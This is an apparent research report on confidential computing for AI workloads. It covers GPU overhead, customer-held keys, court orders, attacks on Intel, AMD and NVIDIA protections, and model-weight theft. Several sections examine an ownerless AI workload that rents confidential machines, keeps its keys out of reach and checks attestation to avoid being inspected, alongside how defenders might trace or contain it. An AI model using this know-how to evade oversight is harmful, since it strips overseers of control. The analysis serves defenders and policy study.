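| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unfixed software | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13% |
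| NVIDIA | B300, fixed software | 1.0 to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, busy server with default settings | 13 to 28% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering prompts | 4 to 8% |

The 2026 figures all come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA makes the chips, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, another confidential-computing company. Most of Yin and Wang's headline figures are also from single runs, so a difference of a few points between rows means little. But the three companies agree that the protection adds almost no overhead to calculation on the GPU, and that software changes can recover much of the performance lost elsewhere. Academic measurements of the H100 also show modest overhead.

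Confidential mode can cause a larger percentage slowdown on a faster GPU, so newer hardware does not automatically reduce the overhead. Yin and Wang ran the same software and workload on two Blackwell products and found that confidential mode reduced performance by about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 finishes its calculations sooner, so the fixed delays take up more of the total time. A tenant that moves to a faster GPU without updating its software could lose a larger share of the performance it pays for.

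Starting up can also be slow. With vLLM's default method, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a confidential B300. They reduced this to 8.4 seconds by opening several secure channels in advance and copying through them in parallel. The delay would matter much more to a tenant that starts and stops machines often than to one that loads a model and leaves it running for weeks.

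Confidential mode slows training more than answering prompts because the GPUs exchange results throughout training. Asad and Grunseid estimate an overhead of 10 to 13% for training on a single server, though one run that used 8-bit numbers took 24% longer per step. Large training runs use many servers. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory, so data sent to another server has to pass through the CVM. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay. They expect much of it to disappear once hardware and drivers support TDISP, a newer standard that would let a CVM exchange data directly with trusted devices.

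Tenants may find it harder to fix a slow program because NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. They can still compare total output with the mode on and off, and the main fixes are public.

### Who rents confidential GPUs?

The best-known users in late 2026 are companies that promise privacy to their own customers. NVIDIA announced that Apple would use NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud to expand Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The AI developer Cohere uses confidential computing in Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer its own copy of a model. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider should be able to read the customer's data. Cohere also plans to publish the service's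 software so that outside auditors can check that it does not record or leak anything.

Several examples in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* involve companies that run someone else's model on their own premises rather than in the cloud. Dell and SpaceXAI, for instance, use confidential computing to protect both the model's weights and the customer's data. Here the AI developer needs protection from its customer, who owns the hardware.

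Tenants can choose from a wide range of sizes. At the small end, Google Cloud offers machines with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which were available in preview in all of its regions by July 2026, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026). B200 and B300 servers support groups of up to eight GPUs. At the large end, NVL72 racks link 72 GPUs. NVIDIA describes the Rubin version as a single protected area covering the whole rack, so a confidential workload could use far more than eight GPUs without using the slower connections between servers.

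Confidential GPUs are also no longer limited to one or two large clouds. Google Cloud, Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale all support confidential deployments, according to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). They may not offer this on every GPU they own, and support may range from a self-service product to an arrangement for a few large customers.

Tenants who rent containers can get the protection too. NVIDIA's design for "confidential containers" runs each group of containers in a small CVM and unpacks the tenant's software there, so the machine's administrator cannot read it.

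It is unclear how much extra, if anything, providers charge for confidential mode, because the announcements list products and partners but not rental prices. The mode is built into the GPUs that providers buy, so it does not require a separate chip. But providers have to maintain compatible processors, firmware and software, and they may also charge more because customers with valuable data will pay it.

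### What Confidential Bare Metal changes

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which extends the protection to whole servers rented without the provider's hypervisor. Jiemian News reports that it lets developers of the most advanced AI models manage their own software on dedicated servers owned by cloud providers or other companies. The launch covers Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and some eight-GPU Rubin systems. Google Cloud is adding support on its A4X Max machines, and Cohere plans to use it for Model Vault.

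A tenant on ordinary bare metal controls the software but has to trust that the provider supplied genuine, unmodified hardware and cannot reach the memory some other way. Confidential Bare Metal adds hardware isolation and attestation. NVIDIA says that model owners operate and verify the environment themselves and keep the infrastructure provider outside the trust boundary.

This could remove some of the provider's software that a CVM tenant has to accept, since a tenant that manages the whole server may be able to replace the first firmware and the virtual TPM. The tenant might also run the Fabric Manager itself and so close the gap that Yin and Wang found, although NVIDIA's product page does not mention this.

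For now, this mainly benefits AI developers that want to put valuable models in data centres they don't own. They can use all of a server's GPUs and avoid the provider's virtualisation software. A tenant that needs only one or two GPUs benefits less, because it has to take the whole machine. CVMs and confidential containers remain cheaper for small jobs.

### Does the cost still deter anyone?

Losing output raises the price of each answer even if the rental price stays the same. A 3% loss makes each answer about 3% more expensive, while a 35% loss makes it about 54% more expensive. If a provider also charged a 10% premium, a tenant with the 3% loss would pay about 13% more per answer.

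Price therefore probably doesn't deter a tenant that runs a trained model on a few recent GPUs with up-to-date software, unless the provider charges a large premium. An ownerless AI workload that only needed to keep its own model running would be such a tenant. It would still have to choose suitable software and settings, but a capable AI system could follow the same public instructions that human engineers use.

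Some tenants still have good financial reasons to avoid confidential mode. A developer training a model across many servers could lose well over a tenth of its computing power. Someone who rents the cheapest gaming GPUs would have to move to more expensive data-centre hardware to get the protection, and that higher price is probably a much bigger obstacle than the few percent of speed lost to encryption.

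## What changes when the customer holds the keys?

A confidential machine's memory key disappears when the machine stops. Anything the tenant wants to keep, such as a model's weights or an AI agent's notes, has to go on a disk, and a different key protects the disk. Whoever can use that key can read the disk, even if they can't read the machine's memory.

Cloud storage normally uses two layers of keys, which AWS calls envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the disk, a root key encrypts the data key, and the provider stores the encrypted data key alongside the disk. If an investigator wants to read a snapshot (a copy of the disk at a particular moment), the provider can supply the snapshot and the encrypted data key, but someone still has to use the root key to decrypt the data key.

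### Four arrangements

By default, the provider keeps the root key and uses it automatically. It can decrypt a snapshot without anyone's cooperation.

With customer-managed keys, the tenant creates a root key in the provider's key service and sets the rules for its use. The key stays inside the provider's hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use keys without revealing them. The provider may still have reasons to use the key. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* lists backups, technical support, suspected abuse and checks that a tenant is obeying the terms of service. Some tenants on Google's more regulated plans can refuse access requested for particular reasons. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* includes a separate code for legal requests.

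A customer can also keep the root key outside the provider's data centres. AWS's *External key stores* describes how AWS sends each request to a key manager that the customer controls. AWS encrypts the data key with its own key, then the customer's key manager encrypts the result again, so neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt it alone. Microsoft began a public preview of a similar service in 2026.

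AWS expects few customers to want to hold their own keys. One of the product's managers compared it to running "your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". If the customer's key manager fails or responds too slowly, the customer can't start machines or open stored files.

In a middle option, the provider houses an HSM that only one customer controls. The location of a key then matters less than who can make the device use it. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, Microsoft cannot recover such a device's keys without secrets that the customer holds offline.

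In the fourth arrangement, attestation-gated release, a key service sends the disk key only to a machine that proves what software it is running. The key service can belong to the provider, the tenant or someone else.

| Arrangement | Who can decrypt a snapshot? | What can an order to the provider yield? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed keys | The provider alone | Readable data |
| Customer-managed keys in the provider's key service | The customer, or the provider's systems if the key's rules allow it | Possibly readable data; the extent of the provider's control is in dispute |
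| Keys in an external service the customer controls | The provider with the customer's key manager; on AWS, the customer also needs AWS | Encrypted data and records of key use |
| Keys released after attestation | A machine that meets the policy, with the key service's cooperation | Encrypted data and records, unless the provider can change the policy or use the key another way |

### What a court order can obtain

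US law requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", and the CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that this includes data stored abroad. In *Key players*, Rogers (2025) argues that a provider with its own root key might have to hand over the key or decrypt the data itself. He thinks the same applies to customer-managed keys in the provider's key service. Rogers works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, and his article promotes independent data centres as a place to keep keys.

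AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* instead calls customer-managed keys "inaccessible to AWS". The two positions are partly about different things, since an HSM can prevent AWS staff from copying a key while AWS's software still uses it for every authorized request. It is less clear whether a court could make AWS authorize a request. AWS says the CLOUD Act creates no new authority to compel decryption, but that doesn't rule out authority under another law.

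A provider can hand over a customer's encryption key only if it has a copy. Microsoft gave the FBI recovery keys for three encrypted laptops in a fraud investigation in Guam, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. It could do so because it had copies in its cloud. Microsoft receives about 20 such requests a year and often can't help because the user never backed up a key with the company.

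The University of Cologne's *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage*, a legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry, concludes that the US disclosure duty probably wouldn't apply to data that only third parties can decrypt. A provider might therefore avoid disclosure by deliberately giving up its ability to decrypt customer data, but the opinion warns that US courts can punish a company for failing to preserve information it should have expected would be needed in a later case. The large providers openly sell customer-held keys, so they evidently consider this risk acceptable.

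European law is more explicit. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) lets authorities in one member state send orders directly to a provider in another. The provider must produce or preserve the data even if it is encrypted, but the regulation does not require it to decrypt the data. The rules have applied since 18 August 2026, and Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at 2% of worldwide turnover. An encrypted snapshot may still be worth preserving, because investigators could find the key later.

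### Why memory and disks need separate protection

Holding the root key does not protect a running machine. When a tenant connects an encrypted disk to an AWS machine, AWS uses the root key to unlock the data key, then keeps the data key in its Nitro hardware. The machine receives readable data and works on it in memory. On a cloud without Nitro's restrictions, the provider could read that memory no matter how carefully the tenant guarded the root key.

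Withdrawing the root key doesn't stop a running virtual machine. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that the machine can continue using its disk because the data key is already in place. The withdrawal takes effect only when someone disconnects the disk and tries to reconnect it. Google Cloud's key-access controls likewise apply only when stored data comes into use.

Memory encryption does not protect data on disk. A confidential virtual machine may use a disk that the provider encrypts with its own key, and the provider can then take a snapshot of the disk and decrypt it. Microsoft lets customers choose to encrypt a confidential machine's operating-system disk with keys bound to that machine. A tenant that protected only its memory could leave model weights, logs and saved passwords readable on the disk.

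Even when a CVM uses an external root key, the provider can still access the disk data if its storage system does the decrypting. The data key is then in the provider's hardware, and readable data passes through the host on its way to the CVM. To prevent this, the CVM has to receive the data key and decrypt the disk itself. The host then gets only encrypted data if it copies the disk or the CVM's private memory.

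### How an attested machine gets its key

Confidential AI, the company where Asad and Grunseid work, gives the example of a developer that licenses a valuable model to a customer. The customer will run the model on its own infrastructure, but the developer doesn't want it to copy the weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* has the developer send the customer an encrypted disk volume and give the key to a separate key service, along with a policy for releasing it. The release then works like this:

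1. **Evidence:** The customer's CVM sends the key service an attestation report that includes a temporary public key.
2. **Policy:** The key service checks the report against the developer's conditions.
3. **Identity of the workload:** The key service checks that the request comes from the approved program, since several programs may share the machine.
4. **Wrapped key:** The key service encrypts, or "wraps", the disk key with the CVM's public key.
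5. **Mounted volume:** The CVM unwraps the disk key and uses it to open the volume. The weights then appear to the approved program as ordinary files, but are readable only in protected memory.

In Azure, one service examines the attestation report and issues a signed token, and another compares the token with the policy and releases the key.

The protection is only as good as the policy for releasing the keys. The sample conditions in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* include that the machine uses AMD SEV-SNP and that it meets Azure's standards. A policy with only those two conditions would release the key to any compliant machine, whatever program it ran. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* gives a stricter example that also requires a German data centre, a machine allocated to the tenant and certificates valid that day.

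Identifying the program is harder than identifying the machine. Confidential AI runs many containers inside one CVM. Because they start after the launch measurement, they all share one attestation report, and a key service that relied on it could give one container another's secrets. The software that manages the containers could normally attest to their identity, but Confidential AI treats that software as hostile. Its policy instead covers the exact program and its starting options, and a container that differs in either gets the encrypted volume but no key.

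### Who controls the key service?

The attestation check achieves little if an outsider can rewrite the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) compares three places to run the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but someone who takes over the tenant's administrator account could easily edit the policy to give themselves access and decrypt the weights.

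The tenant could instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps at another provider. That removes the risk from the cloud account, but the tenant has to build a secure service that checks attestation correctly. The tenant could also run the key service inside a CVM, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This is difficult if the CVM has no secure permanent storage, because the machine has to stay on to keep the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key in all three designs, and suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it for especially risky models.

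These choices also affect what a provider can hand over under a legal order. A provider that runs only the storage can hand over an encrypted volume. A provider that also runs the key service might be able to release the key, if the service's design lets the provider change the policy.

### If the tenant has no owner

When the customer holds the keys, lawful access to the data depends on there being a customer to approach. AWS tries to redirect police requests for business data to the customer. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* says that with Azure's confidential computing, Microsoft cannot read data without the customer's assistance and consent. If an AI workload had no owner, neither company would have anyone to ask, and a court would have nobody to order to unlock the disk.

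The workload would still need help from outside its machine. After a crash and restart, it could read its encrypted disk only if something outside had kept the disk key and released it again. A human tenant could type a passphrase, but an ownerless workload would have to rely on an account, a key service or another machine. Somebody owns the hardware behind each of these and may have records.

The provider's own key service probably holds the easiest records to find. AWS's *Amazon EC2 example two* (2025) shows that creating and mounting one encrypted disk produces several log entries. Such logs could reveal that machines that otherwise seem unrelated use the same key. In the US, investigators need a warrant or court order for a customer's content, but Microsoft says a subpoena is enough for subscriber information and other non-content data.

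An external key manager gives investigators a second place to look. AWS needs the key manager's network address to send it requests, and each request includes the names of the calling account and the key. The key manager can log the same requests. Some key managers hold more detail. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* describes rules that restrict a key to confidential machines in particular Google projects and zones, or with particular names.

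Investigators may have to approach the company that hosts the key manager. Rogers names Equinix and Digital Realty among the data-centre firms that host such equipment. He notes that companies supplying only space and power are usually outside the CLOUD Act, so investigators may need a local court order to seize the device. Even then, they might not get the key, because many HSMs erase their contents when tampered with.

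If a second confidential virtual machine holds the key, its provider can't read the key from memory. But that provider has billing and account records for the second machine, and perhaps records of its connections to the first. If the key exists only in the second machine's memory, switching that machine off would destroy the key, so investigators would have to choose between shutting it down and preserving the evidence.

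Key services could also help with containment. A key service can prevent the workload from reopening its disk by refusing further requests, although the provider would also have to stop the running machine. This wouldn't affect a copy of the workload that used a different key.

These records may not lead to a person. The account may be under a false name or belong to someone whose credentials the workload stole. A workload that kept no secrets on its disk wouldn't need a stored key, but the provider could then read whatever it stored there.

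The legal process may also be slow or unavailable. An order under the European Union regulation requires criminal proceedings over a specific offence that has already happened, so discovering an AI system with no owner might not be enough to obtain one. Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026) gives the usual deadline for producing data as 10 days, or eight hours in urgent cases. If one provider's records lead only to another provider, investigators need a new order and the deadline starts again.

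## Does the protection hold against the provider itself?

The provider owns the server, runs the hypervisor, controls much of the firmware and can send a technician to open the case. Confidential computing is meant to keep out someone with this access. In a security review of TDX, Google (2023) wrote that the technology assures customers that Google cannot access a machine's private information, even with full control of the host's software. But the chipmakers promise much less protection against someone who can physically tamper with the server.

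### What the vendors promise

Intel says that TDX protects memory from software that tries to read it, alter it or replay old contents, but that it provides only partial confidentiality against physical attacks and does not stop physical replay. TDX encryption, like AMD's, always turns the same data at the same address into the same bytes. Someone who watches the memory over time can therefore build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents, but someone who sees the encrypted memory only once cannot.

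In 2020, AMD excluded attacks on a running server's memory connections from its protection, explaining that they were very complex and required a lot of access and resources. AMD also leaves it to the tenant's software to guard against many side channels (unintended traces of a computation, such as its memory access pattern).

NVIDIA's promise is broader in one respect. Its design assumes that an attacker can watch and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026). The promise excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside, which would probably destroy the GPU. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, so Gu and colleagues inferred what the GPU's internal processors do from patents and intercepted messages. They reported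 several security findings to NVIDIA.

The confidential virtual machine (CVM) holds the tenant's code and data before they go to the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the CVM can get at the AI workload without attacking the GPU. Weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's processors therefore matter even to tenants who do almost all their computing on NVIDIA's chips.

ANSSI considers four kinds of attacker: another tenant, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. A cloud provider can be both a malicious administrator and someone with physical access, and ANSSI gives a malicious provider as its example of a physical attacker. The vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks and attacks through the manufacturer, including those by a government that can coerce the manufacturer.

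ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who distrust their provider to choose a different one or use dedicated hardware in a building they control. It still recommends turning on confidential computing wherever it is available, because it makes some attacks harder, including an administrator reading memory directly.

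### Software flaws

Because a provider already controls the host, the most serious flaws are those it can exploit with software alone. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes one in AMD's SEV-SNP. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the server's startup firmware can interfere with how the processor sets up its protections. The attacker can then read and write a CVM's memory, or make altered software produce the same attestation report as the original.

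In about 1,000 laboratory trials, the attack reliably gained access to a machine's memory, taking less than two milliseconds on average, and the machine could not detect failed attempts. The attack also worked after the machine had passed attestation, so a tenant that checked the attestation report at startup would get no warning. Schlüter and colleagues used their own server and did not try the attack on a commercial cloud, partly because it might have damaged the provider's machine. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it and said it could be mitigated.

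Intel does not publish the details needed to test whether its processors have a similar weakness. An earlier Google review considered malicious startup firmware on Intel's TDX and found no weakness.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked attestation on Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. They used only software to extract the fixed secret from which each chip derives its signing keys. An attacker with this secret can sign a report listing any firmware version, including one with all the latest fixes.

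AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack requires first exploiting another flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That isn't very reassuring to a tenant on one of these servers, because the secret was meant to keep the attestation trustworthy even when someone had broken into older firmware. However, a tenant can configure its key service not to release keys to Milan processors.

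Shen and Qin also review many earlier attacks on SEV-SNP. Some exploited mistakes in AMD's firmware or in microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. Others sent a CVM unexpected interrupts that its operating system handled badly. AMD fixed many of the firmware and microcode flaws with updates that raise the version number in the attestation report, so a tenant can refuse to use a server that lacks them.

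### Side channels

A side-channel attack can work without breaking the encryption. The hypervisor still manages a CVM's memory and handles its disk requests, so it can see which pages the machine uses and which parts of the disk it reads.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) used these observations to recover conversations with a language model inside a TDX machine. Some software for running language models saves time by skipping the parts of the model that a given token does not activate, so the tokens affect which memory pages the machine reads. The attacker records the pattern of reads and compares it with the patterns that likely tokens produce in its own copy of the model.

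The reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text similarity where 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7 to 7.2%, so a tenant might not notice. The attack by Jo and colleagues required control of the host but no physical access. It still worked when the tenant had adapted the model with a small add-on that the attacker did not have.

This attack is close to what a defender would want, because it reveals what an AI system is reading and writing. But it works only if the model runs on the main processor rather than a GPU, the software skips inactive parts of the model, and the attacker already has the underlying model's weights. Jo and colleagues tested it on PowerInfer, a program designed to skip inactive parts. A tenant could avoid this attack by using a GPU or different software.

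Other side channels have exposed secrets, including cryptographic keys. AMD's newer processors hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor and restrict its use of performance counters. Shen and Qin describe these changes as responses to earlier attacks. But ANSSI notes that the vendors do not claim to prevent attacks that track which memory pages a virtual machine uses. It adds that some leaks require hardware changes because software cannot fully prevent them.

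### Physical tampering

In 2025, three attacks showed that tampering with a server's memory connections was much cheaper than the vendors' exclusions might suggest. All three use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

WireTap monitors the traffic. It targeted Intel's SGX, an older technology that usually protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine, and let an attacker forge attestation. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) puts its cost at about $1,000. Battering RAM costs under $50 and interferes with the traffic as well as monitoring it. It let an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

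Both attacks work on DDR4 memory, which newer servers have replaced with DDR5. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers thought a more advanced device might work on DDR5 too. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) says the company does not plan any mitigation because the attack is outside its threat model.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues then attacked DDR5 servers from Intel and AMD. They built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could use it to sign a report for a TDX machine that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running AI software unprotected, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. On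 AMD's newest processors, they recovered a signing key from software inside a CVM, despite the feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on current processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

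Some services have responded by checking that a protected machine is in a known data centre, or by accepting only particular processors they know are in a secure place. These checks help against a stranger who buys a server and joins a network from home, but not against the company that runs the data centre. The customer therefore has to trust the provider again, at least not to tamper with the hardware.

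| Attack | Target | Access needed | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABRICKED | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of host software and firmware | Reads and alters a CVM's memory; forges attestation | AMD acknowledged the flaw and said it could be mitigated |
| Shen and Qin's attack | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP | Control of host software and firmware | Forges attestation for any firmware version | AMD said no action was necessary |
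| SparSEEty | Intel TDX, with certain language-model software | Control of host software | Recovers prompts and answers | Vendors do not claim to prevent leaks through page access |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access | Forges attestation | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access | Reads and alters SGX memory; forges SEV-SNP attestation | Out of scope |
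| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of host software | Extracts keys; forges Intel attestation and passes NVIDIA's check | Out of scope |

### Could a provider use these flaws to inspect a suspect?

A provider that suspects one of its confidential machines of running an ownerless AI workload could try to break the protection. The evidence above suggests that a skilled provider would sometimes succeed, but it needs a method that works on the particular machine it suspects.

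Timing is one obstacle. FABRICKED has to interfere with the server before the tenant's machine starts, and SparSEEty has to watch the model load from disk. Fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off, which erases the memory the provider wants to read. The provider would therefore have to prepare a server in advance and get the suspect to start again on it. It could describe the restart as maintenance, but the suspect might take the interruption as a warning and move to another provider, or the suspect's key service might not release the disk key again.

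The attacks also differ in what they reveal. FABRICKED would let the provider search the CVM's memory for prompts, passwords and instructions. An attack that only forges attestation is less direct, since the provider would have to run the tenant's software on an unprotected machine and use the false report to get the tenant's secrets. TEE.fail's equipment could monitor only one of a server's many memory channels at a time, which was enough to extract keys but would be a poor way to copy a whole machine's memory.

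Patching stops many of the software attacks. A provider could leave some servers unpatched on purpose, but their attestation reports would normally show the old version numbers, so a careful tenant would avoid those servers. Unpatched servers would also be easier for criminals to attack. The physical attacks should keep working for longer because the vendors don't plan to fix them on current hardware. New processors could eventually block them too, although better memory encryption would have to avoid slowing large servers down too much.

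The legal position is also uncertain. AWS's customer agreement allows it to access content when necessary to run its service, and a provider might argue that investigating a dangerous workload meets that condition. But secretly breaking a protection that it sold to the customer is very different from fixing a fault. A court order would give the provider a stronger basis, but the EU's rules on electronic evidence do not require providers to decrypt data, and it is unclear whether a court elsewhere could make a provider attack its own product. If the case led to a prosecution, the defence might challenge the evidence on the grounds that FABRICKED lets the provider alter memory as well as read it.

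None of these methods is a practical way to search a large cloud. A technician would have to fit each interposer by hand. A provider could install altered firmware on thousands of servers, but that would break the protection for every customer on them, including hospitals, banks and AI developers. A targeted attack avoids most of that damage, but the provider has to know which tenant to target, and finding the suspect is usually the harder part.

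Even one targeted attack could badly hurt the provider if it became public. Customers pay for confidential machines because they don't want to rely on the provider's restraint, and they would have no way to know that the provider had stopped at one suspect. An attack could also make security research harder. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers need early notice of these flaws so that they can install the fix, but are also potential attackers. If providers started using that notice to inspect tenants, researchers and chipmakers might become reluctant to give it to them.

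These drawbacks matter less to some hosts. A small firm on a GPU marketplace may have no reputation to protect, and an intelligence agency might be able to keep its work with a provider secret. Either could plausibly break into a valuable machine. But neither would give ordinary defenders a routine way to inspect suspect machines, and the small firm may have no interest in looking for ownerless workloads.

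### Tenants who don't check

A provider may not need a research-grade attack if a tenant never checks attestation, since it could run that tenant's workload on an ordinary machine. ANSSI says attestation is difficult to use properly and the available software for linking it to the release of secrets is immature, so many tenants probably do it badly.

Even careful tenants may depend on the provider's startup firmware, and ANSSI warns that gaps in the checks on startup software could let a rogue administrator insert compromised code. A provider could use the same gaps to add its own inspection program. Doing so would probably be easier to repeat than a hardware attack, but it raises the same legal and trust problems. It may become harder, since ANSSI is pressing providers to let customers verify the whole startup process.

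An ownerless workload might make these mistakes too, especially if it copied a standard setup without understanding it. A more capable one could check its attestation reports, refuse to run on old firmware and choose hardware with fewer known weaknesses. The provider would have the best chance of inspecting the least careful workloads, which might also be the easiest to find in other ways.

A customer with an important secret has to worry about any attack that might work, because a single success could expose it. That justifies ANSSI's advice not to rely on confidential computing against a hostile provider. But defenders can't necessarily rely on these attacks, because they would need one that works on the suspect's hardware and software when they need it, and that they have the legal authority to use. A provider could keep a few specially prepared servers for rare cases backed by a court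 order, but the next firmware update might fix the vulnerability they depend on, and the suspect might never rent one of them.

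## Why do customers and AI developers want the provider shut out?

The host of an AI service on rented machines might take the model's weights or the data people send to the service. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes three parties with conflicting concerns. Model owners worry that an administrator will copy their weights, customers worry that the host or the model's owner will read their data, and providers worry that tenants will run malicious code. Confidential computing helps the model owners and customers, but it removes one of the provider's ways of looking for malicious code.

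### Staff with access

Engineers constantly monitor a cloud AI service, and during an outage they can usually log in to live servers with broad privileges. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that it is exceptionally difficult to limit what they do once they have logged in. An administrator backing up a failing server could accidentally copy users' data, and ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access. Even a customer who trusts all of the provider's employees could therefore want nobody to have this access.

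Some of a cloud provider's employees may be dishonest, or under pressure from a criminal or a government. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list recruited insiders among the ways an attacker could get at the keys to a model. Neither they nor Apple gives an example of a cloud provider's employee reading a customer's AI workload, so the size of the risk is hard to judge.

The recent public disputes are about AI companies rather than the cloud providers that host them. Kerner cites reports from September 2026 that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in data retention policy. OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Neither case establishes that anyone misused data, but the customers had no way to check. They needed a service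 whose own operator could not read their data, so shutting out only the cloud provider wouldn't have helped them.

### A compromised hypervisor and other tenants

Someone who takes over the hypervisor of an ordinary server, who might be another tenant, can read every virtual machine on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's list of risks includes flaws that let software escape from a virtual machine into the host or move from one virtual machine to another. A CVM's memory should stay encrypted even after such a takeover, although several known attacks on CVMs start from control of the host.

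For AI models on the large clouds, this threat is mainly hypothetical. Researchers find hypervisor flaws, but there is no well-known case of a thief using one to steal a model. A tenant that fears only its neighbours can also rent the whole server. Cohere gives each Model Vault customer dedicated machines as well as encryption.

### Legal demands from abroad

A company that rents machines from a foreign provider may worry that a foreign court will order the provider to hand over the company's data without telling the company. Governments do ask providers for what they can access. Microsoft, for example, gave laptop recovery keys to the FBI.

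Cohere promises in *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that it would have no readable prompts or answers to hand over, because the keys never leave the trusted execution environment and Cohere stores nothing afterwards. This matters because Cohere is a Canadian company that has agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, while at least some of its encrypted machines run in the United States, according to its *Supported Models*.

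The promise seems to be untested in court. A court might also order the company to install new software that copies the prompts. That software would have a different measurement, so customers' software would not connect to it unless somebody had approved the new measurement. If it were approved, customers would depend on an outside auditor to notice that it leaked data.

Privacy law gives customers another reason to buy confidential computing. NVIDIA states that in many cases regulation requires it in fields such as healthcare and finance. Cohere, which sells to similar customers, says only that the technology supports compliance with the EU's data protection law (GDPR), the US health privacy law (HIPAA) and an auditing standard called SOC 2. Cohere's claim is probably closer to the usual situation, in which encryption makes compliance easier to demonstrate but is not compulsory.

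### A provider that competes with its customer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models and also host models made by their rivals. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this leaves Anthropic exposed to theft, because the weights of its Claude models are stored in many ordinary data centres belonging to all three companies. With a senior executive's approval, a team at one of them could send a new copy of Claude to a machine it had prepared, alter the access logs and extract the weights. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so Habryka concluded that it was probably in breach.

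Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. A colleague said that the policy excludes "sophisticated insiders", and that this exclusion covers the scenario. The colleague also doubted that such teams exist or that executives would approve the theft, at least until AI becomes far more capable. Habryka disagreed that another company's executives could count as Anthropic's insiders, but agreed that the theft was unlikely. He estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

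Nobody in the exchange pointed to a real attempt, and the 6% is a guess. The scenario also involves physical access, which current confidential VMs protect against poorly. Encryption would make this theft slower and harder to explain away, but a determined provider might still succeed.

### Who is excluded from what?

A CVM shuts out the host, but it takes further work to also shut out the company that runs the AI service, because that company writes the software inside the CVM.

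Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic published a blueprint for this in 2025. A small program inside the TEE loads the weights and runs the model. The provider starts the program but can exchange data with it only through a fixed channel. The user's software checks the program's attestation, then encrypts the prompt so that only the program can read it. The provider sees neither the prompt nor the weights, the model's owner doesn't see the prompt, and the user doesn't see the weights. In a simpler version, the provider decrypts the prompts first, so the design protects only the weights.

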